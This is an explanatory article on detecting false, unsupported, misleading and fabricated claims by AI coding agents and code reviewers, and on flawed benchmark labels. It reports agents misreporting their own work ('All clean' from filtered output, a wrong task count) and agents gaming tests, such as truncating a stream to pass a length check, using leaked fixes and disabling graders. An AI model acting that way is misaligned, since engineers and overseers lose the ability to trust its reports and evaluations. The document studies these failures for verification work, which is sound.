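# Testing AI Developer Tools: How to Detect Wrong or Misleading Analysis by the Model

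## What AI developer tools assert, and how an assertion can be wrong

AI developer tools are programs that use large language models to help people write, review and run software. The first popular ones completed a line of code as the programmer typed. Current ones also work through problems on their own and state what they found, such as what a function does, why a server failed, whether a change is safe to release, or which tests passed. Engineers act on these statements, often without redoing the work behind them. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026), the tool's account of a job often becomes the main record of what it changed for the developer and any later agent that takes over the job.

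A developer can run the code an AI tool writes to see whether it works, but the tool's statements about the code have no built-in test like this. Different kinds of statements need different evidence.

### The tools and the records they leave

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is a language model that works on software by itself, reading and editing files and running commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's work as a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying. If a developer types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model picks each step based on the result of the last one, and a long job can take dozens of steps.

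An AI code reviewer reads a change proposed by a person or another agent, called a pull request on GitHub, and comments on the lines where it finds a problem. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a product in which several agents read the change in parallel, each looking for a different class of fault. A further step checks the possible faults against how the code actually behaves, and the product posts those that pass with a severity label. A review takes 20 minutes on average. GitHub's reviewer, Copilot, usually takes less than 30 seconds, according to GitHub. By default, neither product approves or blocks a change, so people still decide whether to accept it, based partly on the comments.

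An incident-diagnosis assistant works on systems that are already in use. The Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent) from Amazon Web Services (AWS) starts when an alert or a support ticket comes in. It compares telemetry (measurements and logs from running systems) with recent code changes and deployments, then names a root cause and proposes a mitigation plan. It also makes smaller judgements. AWS's *Autonomous incident response* describes a triage stage that decides whether to link a new alarm to an existing investigation. Engineers can undo incorrect links.

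The transcript is the full record of a session, including every message, command and command output. Claude Code writes it to a plain text file on the developer's machine. The report is the tool's account of what it did and found, usually its final message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "outcome" for the state of the world after the session, which is distinct from both the transcript and the report. If a booking agent ends its session with "Your flight has been booked", the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

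An agent's report can omit details that are in the transcript, because the agent may write it from summaries of the work. When a session grows too long for the model to hold, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which may leave out detailed instructions from early on. Subagents, which an agent launches to do part of a job, also return only a summary. The full transcript is better evidence, but it has to be saved. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, lost some transcripts before discovering that the software deletes them after 30 days by default.

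### Five kinds of claim

A claim is a single statement in an analysis or report that someone can check on its own. Leith studied a 21,000-line program written entirely by Anthropic's Claude models and sorted the models' statements to the user into facts, explanations of a mechanism, diagnoses of a cause and proposed fixes. Tools also make a fifth kind of claim, about their own actions.

An invented example illustrates all five. An online shop sends some customers two confirmation emails for one order, and an engineer asks a coding agent to find the cause and fix it.

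| Kind of claim | Example from the agent's report | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the code or data | "Three places in the code call the function that sends the email." | A search of the code |
| Explanation of how something works | "If a worker does not confirm a job within 30 seconds, the queue gives the same job to a second worker." | Reading the queue's code, or running it |
| Diagnosis of a cause | "Customers got two emails because the mail server was slow on Tuesday." | The server's log, and a test that separates this cause from others |
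| Proposed fix | "Recording each order number after sending, and skipping recorded numbers, will stop the duplicates." | Making the change and watching for duplicates |
| Account of the tool's own actions | "I added the check and ran the test suite: all 212 tests pass." | The transcript |

Sorting assertions by kind matters because the evidence for each kind becomes available at a different time. Leith checked facts and explanations against the code as it stood when the model made the statement. Diagnoses and fixes had to be checked later, diagnoses by whether a repair aimed at the supposed cause removed the symptom, and fixes by whether the proposed change was still in place. Facts also had the lowest error rate, and proposed fixes the highest.

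These kinds of assertion can overlap. "Full suite green: 1174 passed, 0 failed" counts as a plain fact in Leith's scheme, but it also describes something the agent did. It belongs with the fifth kind here because the transcript can show whether the agent ran the tests, on which version of the code, and with what result. One statement can also contain two claims. In a case from Leith's project, the model correctly identified which nine data fields had changed but confused which of two routines was doing the decoding. A checker who gave that statement a single mark would fail to record either the correct claim or the error. Diagnoses need a similar split, and Leith's list of verdicts includes one for a right conclusion reached through a wrong mechanism.

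Some of what a tool writes is not a claim, so Leith did not score questions, opinions, statements of intent, or admissions that the cause was still unknown.

### Ground truth and oracles

Ground truth is the facts as established by evidence that does not depend on the tool's output. For example, a search of the code can establish how many places call the email function.

An oracle is the procedure for deciding whether an answer counts as right, such as a test suite, an expert's label or a comparison with a stored answer. It is a stand-in for the ground truth, though people often talk as if the two were the same, and its verdict can be wrong. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking. The model found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but it failed the test as written.

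Sometimes no available procedure can determine whether a claim is right. Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims from real sessions, and 56 stayed unresolved because the records did not show the state of the work at the time. Leith labeled such claims "unreproducible" and left them out of the accuracy figures. A checker needs a similar verdict, because counting undecidable claims as right or wrong would change the error rate.

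### False, unsupported, misleading, fabricated

A claim is false when ground truth contradicts it. If a search finds four places that call the email function, the report's claim that there are three is false, and an engineer who relies on it may leave one of them unfixed.

A claim is unsupported when it goes beyond the evidence the tool had. Suppose the agent read the queue's code, saw that a slow mail server could produce duplicates, and never opened the server's log. If it reports that a slow server caused the duplicates, it is presenting a reasonable guess as a finding. The engineer then opens the log and finds 40-second delays on Tuesday evening, followed by duplicates for the delayed orders and no others. The diagnosis was right, but it was unsupported when the agent wrote it, because the transcript would have looked the same if the server had been running normally. Yang and colleagues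 therefore distinguish unsupported claims from false ones, noting that a gap in support "does not by itself establish factual falsity".

In one real case that was never resolved, an application played no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving audio from the others. In the final report, this became a flat statement that the component's output carries no audio data. Nothing in the session had isolated that component as the cause, nor did later diagnostics.

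Deciding how much support a claim needs takes some judgement. Yang and colleagues counted a claim as unfaithful only if annotators could identify how it went beyond what the records established; the fact that nobody had run a test was not enough. Teams can also set their own standard. Anthropic suggests that users of its reviewer require a file and line number for every claim about behaviour, rather than "an inference from naming", which is the mistake of assuming that a function's name accurately describes what it does.

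A claim can be true and still mislead by what it omits. A report that all 212 tests in the shop's suite pass may be true even if none of them exercises the email queue. The engineer reads it as evidence that the repair works, but it isn't. In a real session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting, and filtered the output to lines containing "Checked". This left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The line was genuine, but Biome can print it alongside error messages, which the filter would have hidden, and a later check did find a formatting error. Quoted alone, the line would have been true but misleading. The agent went further and reported "All clean", which the filtered output could not support.

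A fabrication is a specific detail, such as a number, a name or a source, that a tool presents as something it found although nothing produced it. If the agent in the shop case had written that the mail server took 41 seconds to answer on average, and no command in the transcript had returned that figure or anything from which to compute it, the figure would be a fabrication, even if the log later turned out to show an average of 41 seconds. Fabrication is an extreme form of missing support. The agent's guess about the slow server was milder, because it started from code the agent had read. Fabrication deserves its own name because a precise detail looks as if it was measured.

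So more than one of the four labels can apply to the same assertion. "False" concerns whether the assertion matches the facts, "unsupported" and "fabricated" concern what evidence the tool had, and "misleading" concerns what a reader will conclude. For example, a made-up response time is fabricated and can easily be false as well.

### False alarms and missed faults

Code reviewers and incident assistants repeatedly report that something is faulty. The two possible errors are a false alarm, where the tool reports correct code or a healthy system as faulty, and a missed fault, where it fails to report a real fault.

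A missed fault is hard to check because the tool may have written nothing about it. When Anthropic's reviewer finds nothing, it marks the pull request as having no detected issues and may add a short comment confirming this. That is accurate about what the reviewer detected, but a hurried reader will take it to mean that the change has no faults. GitHub warns that Copilot may not spot every problem in a pull request and sometimes makes mistakes, and tells users to validate its reviews.

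The same vocabulary applies to programs that check reports. Yang and colleagues built one, FaithDetector, which compares each claim in a report with the transcript. In one session, the agent reported that an installation command had generated a file. The file was absent beforehand, and the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The human annotators had accepted the claim, so the flag counted as a false alarm. It would have been correct under a rule that required direct confirmation of every result.

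### When the work succeeds and the report is wrong

A test that checks only whether the task got done can miss a false report. In another of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. The agent had created and saved all four files, so a test of the task itself would have passed. The wrong total also appeared in a project status file, so it had to be corrected there as well as in the conversation.

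An agent can also fail at the task but report accurately, for example if it cannot reproduce the duplicate emails, changes nothing and reports both facts. Because task success does not show whether the report is accurate, an evaluation of both has to score them separately.

### Why intent can stay open

People who catch an agent in a false report often ask whether it lied. Lying normally means stating something one believes to be false in order to deceive. To show that a language model lied, an investigator would need evidence of what the model believed and intended, and a transcript may not contain evidence of either. The definitions above don't depend on whether the model lied. To apply them, a checker needs the claim, the evidence the tool had, and ground truth where it is available.

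Real sessions suggest that this is the practical order of work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,118 episodes, taken from 20,574 sessions, in which developers pushed back against something an agent had done. A language model labelled the form and cause of each failure. Where the agent had misreported its own work, 48.17 percent of the cause labels were "cannot determine", meaning that the conversation showed the failure but not its source. Human readers had similar trouble. Two researchers independently labelled 100 episodes and agreed on the form in 79 percent of cases and on the cause in 65 percent. The available cause labels were fairly mundane, such as acting too early or losing track of earlier context, and an intention to deceive would presumably be even harder to infer from a log.

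In one of Leith's examples, a user could not find a file that the model had pointed to. The model explained that the file was in its own sandbox, which the user's command line could not reach. Twelve lines later, it ran the same command inside that sandbox, got the same error, and suggested that the file had disappeared during a long wait. Both explanations were wrong. The file had never existed, because an unrelated outage had made every attempt to create it fail silently. A reader could take this for bluffing or for two careless guesses, and asking the model which it was would only produce another claim to check. Either way, the engineer has two wrong diagnoses. The motive matters more to whoever trains the model, since a fix for careless guessing might do nothing about deception.

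## Checking an analysis claim by claim against the software

An agent's analysis usually mixes right and wrong statements, so an engineer learns little from a single verdict on all of it. Such verdicts are also unstable. In *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model graded answers to developers' questions about real programs, using either overall ratings or a checklist of separate technical points, with five runs of the grading. For answers from Claude Opus 4.5, the standard deviation between runs was 3.5 percent for the overall score and 1.5 percent for the checklist. One answer got 50 percent in one run and 90 percent in another because the grader first treated an extra statement as contradicting the reference answer, then as a useful elaboration. Clear writing was also not a reliable sign of accuracy. GPT-5.2 earned about 85 percent of the points for clarity and 60 percent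 of those for technical content.

That checklist came from the accepted answer to each question, so it mostly shows what a model left out. To find what an agent got wrong, a checker has to start from the agent's own statements.

### Splitting the answer

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted 76,537 claims from the reasoning that coding agents write before each action. They split the text as finely as they could while keeping each claim's subject, conditions and scope.

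Suppose the agent in the duplicate-email case had written: "A mail job times out after 30 seconds and the queue then gives it to a second worker, which isn't ideal. Only the nightly export bypasses the queue. I'll tidy that up next." This contains four claims: a job times out after 30 seconds, a timed-out job goes to a second worker, the nightly export bypasses the queue, and nothing else does. The last claim is easy to miss because it comes from the single word "only", and it takes the most work to check because it covers the whole program.

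Careless splitting can create errors that the agent didn't make, such as when the checker drops a condition and makes a true claim false. *TriQua* (2026), a paper on checking the factual accuracy of text, instructs its splitter to keep a "not" inside the claim it belongs to. A sentence like "It does the same there" has to be rewritten to state what it refers to before anyone can check it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) does this rewriting before the splitting, and lets the process stop with "Cannot be decontextualized" when the surrounding text doesn't show what a sentence refers to.

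The check doesn't cover opinions ("which isn't ideal") or intentions ("I'll tidy that up next"). It doesn't cover advice either, such as "you should raise the timeout", but advice often comes with a claim about what the change would achieve, such as "raising the timeout will stop the duplicates", and that claim does need checking.

Hedged statements are harder to classify. Leith left them unscored, while Wang and colleagues counted tentative conclusions as claims. One of their cases supports counting them. An agent working on forum software had to reserve certain tags for privileged users and wondered whether to compare tags case-sensitively. It wrote "Probably exact" and continued. The software converts every tag to lower case before storing it, so an ordinary user could still create the reserved tag "locked" by typing LOCKED. A checker can score hedged claims and tally them separately,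 so that the results include such guesses without treating them as firm assertions.

A long session produces more claims than most people will check, so they have to choose. Leith's study split 678 responses into 9,967 parts and kept the 6,818 that appeared in a concluding paragraph, a bold takeaway or a summary table, where a reader is most likely to look. Another way to choose is by what depends on the claim, so for a code change it makes sense to begin with the claims that the changed lines rely on. Wang and colleagues found false claims in 96.7 percent of the runs that solved their task, so finding one is little evidence that a run failed. In the runs that did fail, they could link only about one false claim in 26 directly to a defect in the code. But when they corrected one of these linked claims just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the defect in 89 percent of cases.

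### Evidence, version and verdict

Rerunning a command or searching the code is enough to check many simple factual claims. When a search finds nothing, a person still needs to review the result before the checker marks the claim false. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. Their program could not find 2,182 of them, but in a sample reviewed by hand, only 42 percent of these were real errors. The rest included placeholders, files generated during the build, and text the program misread.

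Searching the code for a name is not enough to check a claim about behaviour. Of the false claims that Wang and colleagues confirmed by hand, 53.3 percent misstated what a real piece of code does or must do, and only 11.3 percent referred to something wrong or nonexistent. In one case, an agent added a method called "validate" to a group of settings and claimed that the program would call it on loading, "because it has a validate method". A search would find the method, which would seem to confirm the claim. Tracing the loading code shows that it validates only the top-level groups, not this one, so the program kept accepting settings it should have rejected.

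Running a small piece of the program is often the most direct way to test a claim. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) built minimal runnable examples of the code behind each of 15 questions and wrote test cases that demonstrate the right answer. Each scoring guide, meant for grading many answers, took an average of 12 person-hours, but an engineer can often check one doubtful claim with a few lines of code.

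The project's own documents are weaker evidence than its code, because they are also claims. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already violated at least 33 of them on the day they were written. Some of these rules described the design the team wanted to reach. An agent could repeat such a rule as a description of the current code, and a checker who consulted the same document would agree.

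Checking a diagnosis or proposed fix may have to wait until the project's later history is available. Even then, the diagnosis needs its own tests, because a symptom can go away when the diagnosis is wrong.

The checker has to use the version of the software that the claim was about. If the agent reports three calls to the email function and a colleague adds a fourth next week, the report was still right. Ghimire and Damian replayed each project's history and estimated that 56 percent of the real errors in file and folder names were wrong from the start, while the rest had been right until someone moved or deleted the file. Searching only today's code can't distinguish between these two kinds of error. Among the claims that went stale and had a known date, the median time from writing the claim to removal of the path was 20 days.

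Checking claims against the code the agent saw requires recording the commit, which is the saved version of the code, and saving any uncommitted edits. Wang and colleagues gave their checking program a fresh copy of the code as it stood at the start of each task. They withheld the agent's later edits and the test results so that the task's outcome could not influence the verdict.

Claims that cannot be settled get their own verdict, and there can be enough of them to change the error rate noticeably. The checking program in that study supported 62,587 claims, refuted 8,540 and left 5,410 unresolved. The refuted claims are 11.2 percent of the total, or 12.0 percent if the unresolved ones are left out. Counting the unresolved ones as errors would raise the rate to 18.2 percent. Anyone who publishes an error rate should therefore also give the number of unresolved claims. Each verdict of true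 or false should cite its evidence, such as a line of code or the output of a command, so that a second person can repeat the check.

### What Leith found

Leith applied this kind of procedure to the complete development history of Extractor, the 21,000-line program that Claude wrote to recover the definitions of data formats from compiled Apple software. Development took several weeks, 25 sessions and 678 user instructions. Leith sampled about 3,900 claims from the 6,818 prominent parts of the responses, including extra claims of the rarer kinds so that their figures would not rest on a few cases. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (run through OpenAI's Codex tool) scored the sample.

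| Kind of claim | Accurate, Claude scorer | 95% confidence interval | Accurate, Codex scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | 2,321 of 2,461 (94.3%) | 93.3–95.2% | 2,305 of 2,443 (94.4%) |
| Explanation of a mechanism | 381 of 418 (91.1%) | 88.0–93.5% | 376 of 420 (89.5%) |
| Diagnosis of a root cause | 275 of 308 (89.3%) | 85.3–92.3% | 275 of 304 (90.5%) |
| Proposed design fix | 565 of 712 (79.4%) | 76.2–82.2% | 566 of 709 (79.8%) |

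In one factual error, the model told the user that four functions were "called millions of times". It had counted the calls 33 seconds earlier, and the most frequently called of the four had run 296,681 times.

The figure for design fixes is low mostly because it counts a proposal as accurate only if the user adopted it and it worked. Under the Claude scorer, users had declined 107 of the 712 proposals, often because of cost, risk or doubt that the benefit was worth the trouble. Excluding declined proposals, 565 of 605 were accurate, or 93.4 percent, and the Codex figure becomes 92.2 percent. The adjusted figures are better estimates of how often an adopted fix worked, but they may overstate the accuracy of the proposals as a group, since users also decline ideas because they are bad. In one case the model proposed raising a limit on how far the program scans, and the user asked for a test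 first. The model tried three settings on 752 lists of values, and none recovered anything extra. If the scorer labels such a case "not adopted", the adjusted figure leaves out a real error.

Excluding design fixes, between 21.6 and 23.0 percent of responses contained at least one inaccurate claim, depending on the scorer. Including them raises the share to 29.5 percent for both scorers. These figures probably underestimate the share for whole responses, because the sample covered only part of each response and errors in unscored claims were not counted.

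A script first gathered evidence for each claim by rerunning code, searching the code and reading its history. Claude then scored the claim and could look for more evidence, and this process repeated until no new evidence turned up. About 60 percent of claims needed no extra round. Both models scored claims from the resulting files, starting with 20 claims. A human researcher read their disagreements, clarified the scoring rules where there was a pattern, and then extended the scoring in stages to the full sample.

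The researcher also checked 200 verdicts that found a fault and 200 that found none. Agreement with the models ranged from 93.3 percent for design fixes to 98.2 percent for facts, and applying the researcher's corrections would have changed no accuracy figure by more than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models applied the rules as a person would. The agreement between the two models is weaker support than it looks, because both used the same evidence, which Claude had helped to collect, and the researcher had revised the rules to reduce their disagreements. Model scorers can also miss the same faults.

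A bigger problem with applying the percentages more widely is that they describe one project, one user and one family of models. Rates measured elsewhere are quite different. Mohammed and colleagues put their 15 questions, all of which required careful reasoning about code, to 20 models of the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generation. On average, 58.3 percent of responses contained something false. Wang and colleagues estimated that at least 9.6 percent of the claims in their agents' reasoning were false, after allowing for mistakes by the checking program. Before that allowance, the rate was 5.5 percent for claims about what the task required, 13.5 percent for claims about existing code and 14.7 percent for claims about what a fix would achieve. Those claims include early guesses that an agent may correct before it reports anything, so a higher rate than Leith's is not surprising. A team that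 wants to know how far to trust its own tool has to check a sample of that tool's claims.

Leith also measured errors in the code itself, as distinct from errors in statements about it. The agent often fixes such errors before saving its work, so they leave no trace in the project's history. Leith therefore searched the transcripts for a failed test run followed by an edit and then a passing run. In some of these sequences, the agent had broken the code on purpose to see whether a test would fail. A model sorted the sequences by cause, and a human checked every one it classed as a defect.

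Of 105 code-generation events with a usable transcript, 15 (14.3 percent) contained a real error that the tests caught before the agent committed the code. Eight of the errors were in newly written tests, and four (3.8 percent of events) were in the program's own logic. In the other three, the agent had made a correct change but had not updated the tests or scripts that depended on it. The count does not include errors that the tests missed.

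### How small error rates add up

An engineer often relies on several claims at once. If a conclusion needs five claims, each has a 94 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.94⁵ ≈ 0.73.

If a conclusion depends on five claims, each with an independent 94 percent chance of being right, the chance that at least one is false is more than a quarter. With ten such claims, the chance that all are right drops to 54 percent. For a 95 percent chance that all five are right, each would need to be about 99 percent reliable.

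The claims in a real analysis are not independent, partly because one is often a premise for the next. If the agent misreads how the queue handles a timeout, its diagnosis of the duplicate emails will probably be wrong, and so will the fix based on it. Claims can also share a source, such as an outdated document or a misread file.

An error in one part of an answer may make later errors more likely, even when the later parts don't logically depend on it. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) gave more than 50 models tasks with long, exact answers, such as multiplying matrices. When 15 percent of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. Differences in problem difficulty could explain this, so the researchers altered earlier items in the models' own answers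 and had the models produce the next item again. They used a task in which each letter of a DNA sequence has a fixed partner, so one item's correct value never depends on another's. Adding errors to the earlier items still lowered accuracy, and by more than correcting errors raised it.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) reports a similar pattern when models were asked for five facts in one answer. Accuracy fell from 45 to 24 percent after three errors in a row. The models were small and the questions were general knowledge. Neither study measured the size of the effect when an agent explains a program.

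The share of fully correct answers depends on whether errors cluster. Suppose 100 answers contain five claims each and 94 percent of the claims are right, which leaves 30 false claims. If the errors are independent, about 73 answers are entirely right. If every error falls in a different answer, 70 are. If errors always occur together, six answers are wrong throughout and the other 94 are entirely right. The 73 percent figure, which comes from multiplying the accuracy rates of the five claims, is therefore close to the worst case, and clustering makes a fully correct answer more likely.

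Clustering also means that answers with errors tend to contain more of them. About 8 percent of Leith's responses contained two or more errors. If each response made five independent claims, each with a 94 percent chance of being correct, only about 3 percent would. Longer responses, which contain more claims, may account for some or all of the difference. Still, a checker who finds one false claim has reason to check the rest of that answer more closely, starting with the claims that build on the false one or come from the same source.

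## When the reference answer is wrong

Checking claims one at a time is slow, so people who test a tool on hundreds of cases usually score it against stored answers. If a stored answer is wrong, a correct analysis counts as an error, and a tool that makes the same mistake gets full credit.

Most reference answers come from test suites, past fixes or expert labels. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, uses all three. Each task pairs a problem report from an open-source Python project with the fix that the project accepted and the tests that came with it. A model is given the report and the old code. Its change to the code counts as correct if the changed code passes the tests that the old code failed and still passes those that the old code passed. Three software engineers screened each task beforehand.

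Researchers also use such tests to grade other tools. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) runs the official tests on agents' patches to determine which ones an AI reviewer should accept. This method penalizes a reviewer for a false alarm when it finds a real bug that the tests miss.

### Tests that are too weak or too strict

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for patches that pass a benchmark's tests but don't do what the task asks. An agent lists the requirements in the task description and writes new tests for those the patch may violate. A new test counts against the patch only if the reference solution passes it, the patch fails it, and a second agent agrees that the description requires the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 1,545 (34.4 percent) failed this check.

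In one of these tasks, a test only compared the lengths of two compressed data streams. An agent cut one stream to one byte shorter than the other, with the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The patch passed, although the shortened stream was no longer a valid compressed stream.

The check rejected 7.6 percent of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2 percent on its harder successor SWE-bench Pro, and 43.5 percent on DeepSWE, whose tests were written from scratch to avoid this weakness. These rates are only roughly comparable because the patches came from different models. They also depend on a language model's reading of each task. A version of the method that uses less computation, by reusing each new test on every patch for the same task, rejected more patches, but the full method agreed with only 49 percent of those rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute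 the disagreement mainly to ambiguous task descriptions. Both versions rely on the reference solution being right, so they can't detect a fault that it shares with the patch.

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one problem with a mathematical function, but its tests come from a fix for three problems.

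The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. But even if every other task is sound, about 16 percent of the 500 tasks are flawed. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10 percent.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human check judged 27.4 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, while a panel of engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. An independent audit, described in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The auditors agree that the problem is large, but their differing estimates show that deciding whether a task is broken also takes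 judgement.

Some test suites contain inputs that the task rules out. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) describes this as a known fault in the tests for CodeContests and TACO, two collections of programming problems. A correct program can fail such a test because nobody specified what it should do with the input.

### Answers the model has already seen

Even a correct reference answer is of little use for testing a model if it was in the model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects that many companies train their models on. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about the tasks over up to 15 turns, and each model reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task when given a short piece of its description.

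Contamination can hide a flaw in the tests. A solution passes one task's tests only if it adds a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't require. While working on this task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the project in question, had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A programmer who didn't know this could solve the stated problem and still fail the tests. OpenAI's evidence shows that models have memorized some of the answers, but it doesn't measure how much this raises their scores.

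Agents can also find the answer during the test. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes a search through old test logs at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. Some agents had looked up newer versions of the code, which contained the fix, and others had disabled the checks that would have failed them. On SWE-bench Verified, agents successfully used leaked solutions in at least 0.1 percent of logs and gamed the grader in at least 0.2 percent. On an internal security benchmark, the rate of successful cheating was at least 4.8 percent.

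### Experts as the reference

Expert judgement avoids some of these problems, but experts disagree with each other and with tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) review 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. It also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted, and didn't tell them who had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes.

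METR used that 68 percent as the baseline acceptance rate for a good patch. After this adjustment, maintainers would still reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but didn't meet the project's style standards. Only the rejections for faulty behaviour contradict the test results, because the tests don't measure style.

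The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. For anyone building a reference set, the result for the human fixes will probably hold up longer than the result for the agents. If experienced maintainers reject almost a third of the changes their own projects once accepted, a single expert's verdict is an unreliable label.

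METR also had maintainers review some patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and they found a valid patch for only one task. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit may arise because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a model kept failing, where overly strict tests are likely to be more common.

### The dispute over AI code reviewers

A dispute over whether AI reviewers reject too much correct code clearly shows how far bad labels can distort a conclusion. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. The programs came from the public collections HumanEval, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) and QuixBugs. Each requirement had one program labelled correct and one labelled buggy.

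With the shortest prompt, the model had to answer yes or no. With the longest, it also had to explain a "no" and fix the code. GPT-4o rejected 26.2 percent of the correct HumanEval programs with the short prompt and 73.2 percent with the long one. Across all models and collections, the average false-alarm rate (the share of programs labelled correct that a model rejected) rose from 41.9 to 60.7 percent. The rate of missed faults fell only from 11.5 to 7.9 percent.

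Jin and Chen concluded that asking for explanations and fixes leads models to report faults that don't exist. In almost half of the false alarms that came with a reason, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that showed it. Their conclusion assumes that the programs labelled correct really were correct, which the paper lists as a limitation.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and also checked the labels. The MBPP tests had never run. Each test file defined a function containing three assertions, lines that raise an error if a result is wrong, but nothing called the function. Any program that loaded passed, including all 533 labelled correct and 252 labelled buggy. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the programs labelled correct passed and none of those labelled buggy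 did.

This mistake disabled a check that could have exposed wrong labels. It didn't directly produce the false alarms, because Jin and Chen took each label from the program's version, not from a test run. The wrong labels counted for more because programs were repeated. The 533 MBPP pairs covered only 91 different requirements, and eight defective programs labeled "correct" appeared 46 times in total. At least 28 programs labeled "buggy" were apparently correct except for broken indentation, which the long prompt told the models to ignore.

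Farrag then ran every program against the strongest public tests available and removed those that wouldn't compile or whose labels the tests contradicted. This audited set also included Java translations of the HumanEval tasks. Later checks against the written requirements still found defects in 79 of its 424 "correct" programs. Many of the 79 were Java programs that failed on very large or negative numbers. A search through programs that the models had rejected confirmed 39 of these defects, and in 29 cases a model had already identified the defect in its review. Farrag corrected the labels a second time to produce the "adjudicated set."

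| Models and labels | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation and fix | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | Models, settings and means of access |
| Farrag's six models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% | Labels; Java added; repeats removed; stricter reading of verdicts; different averaging |
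| Farrag's six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | Labels |

### Newer models or better labels?

Better labels can't explain the fall from 60.7 to 20.3 percent, because both figures use the original labels. Newer models are the obvious explanation, and a comparison within the replication is consistent with that. With the long prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6 percent of the correct audited programs, while the stronger Claude Opus rejected 3.8 percent. But Farrag also changed the sampling settings, the system prompt and the method of accessing the models, so the 40-point drop doesn't measure model progress alone.

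The fall from 20.3 to 16.0 percent mixes several changes. Farrag's figures for the Python collections allow a cleaner comparison because the answers and the way of reading verdicts stay the same. Averaged over the three collections, the rate drops from 20.3 to 14.1 percent when audited labels, with repeats removed, replace the original ones. The Java programs had a higher rate, 21.5 percent, which raised the overall figure to 16.0 percent. The last drop, from 16.0 to 5.9 percent, comes from the labels.

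Changing the models and settings cut the measured rate to about a third of its original value. The better labels, with the smaller changes that came with them, cut it to less than a third of what remained. But wrong labels alone can't explain the original result. Even if a fifth of Jin and Chen's "correct" programs were defective, roughly the share Farrag found in the audited set, and their models rejected all of those, the models would still have rejected about half of the programs that really were correct.

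The long prompt still led all six models to raise more false alarms on the audited labels, but the average increase was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 18.8 in the original study. On the adjudicated labels, the increase was 2.2 points. Jin and Chen were right about the direction of the effect, but a team using current models would badly overestimate its size if it relied on their figures.

### What the fixes and test runs added

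The long prompt raised more false alarms, but it also gave developers fixes they could test. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its fix passed the task's tests in 93.1 percent of reviews, or 85.1 percent where the strongest test suites were available. Models acting as judges rated 99.5 percent of the explanations as identifying the planted defect. Fixes for correct code were riskier. After Farrag excluded the programs with known defects, 35 of 121 such fixes (28.9 percent) failed the tests or didn't run.

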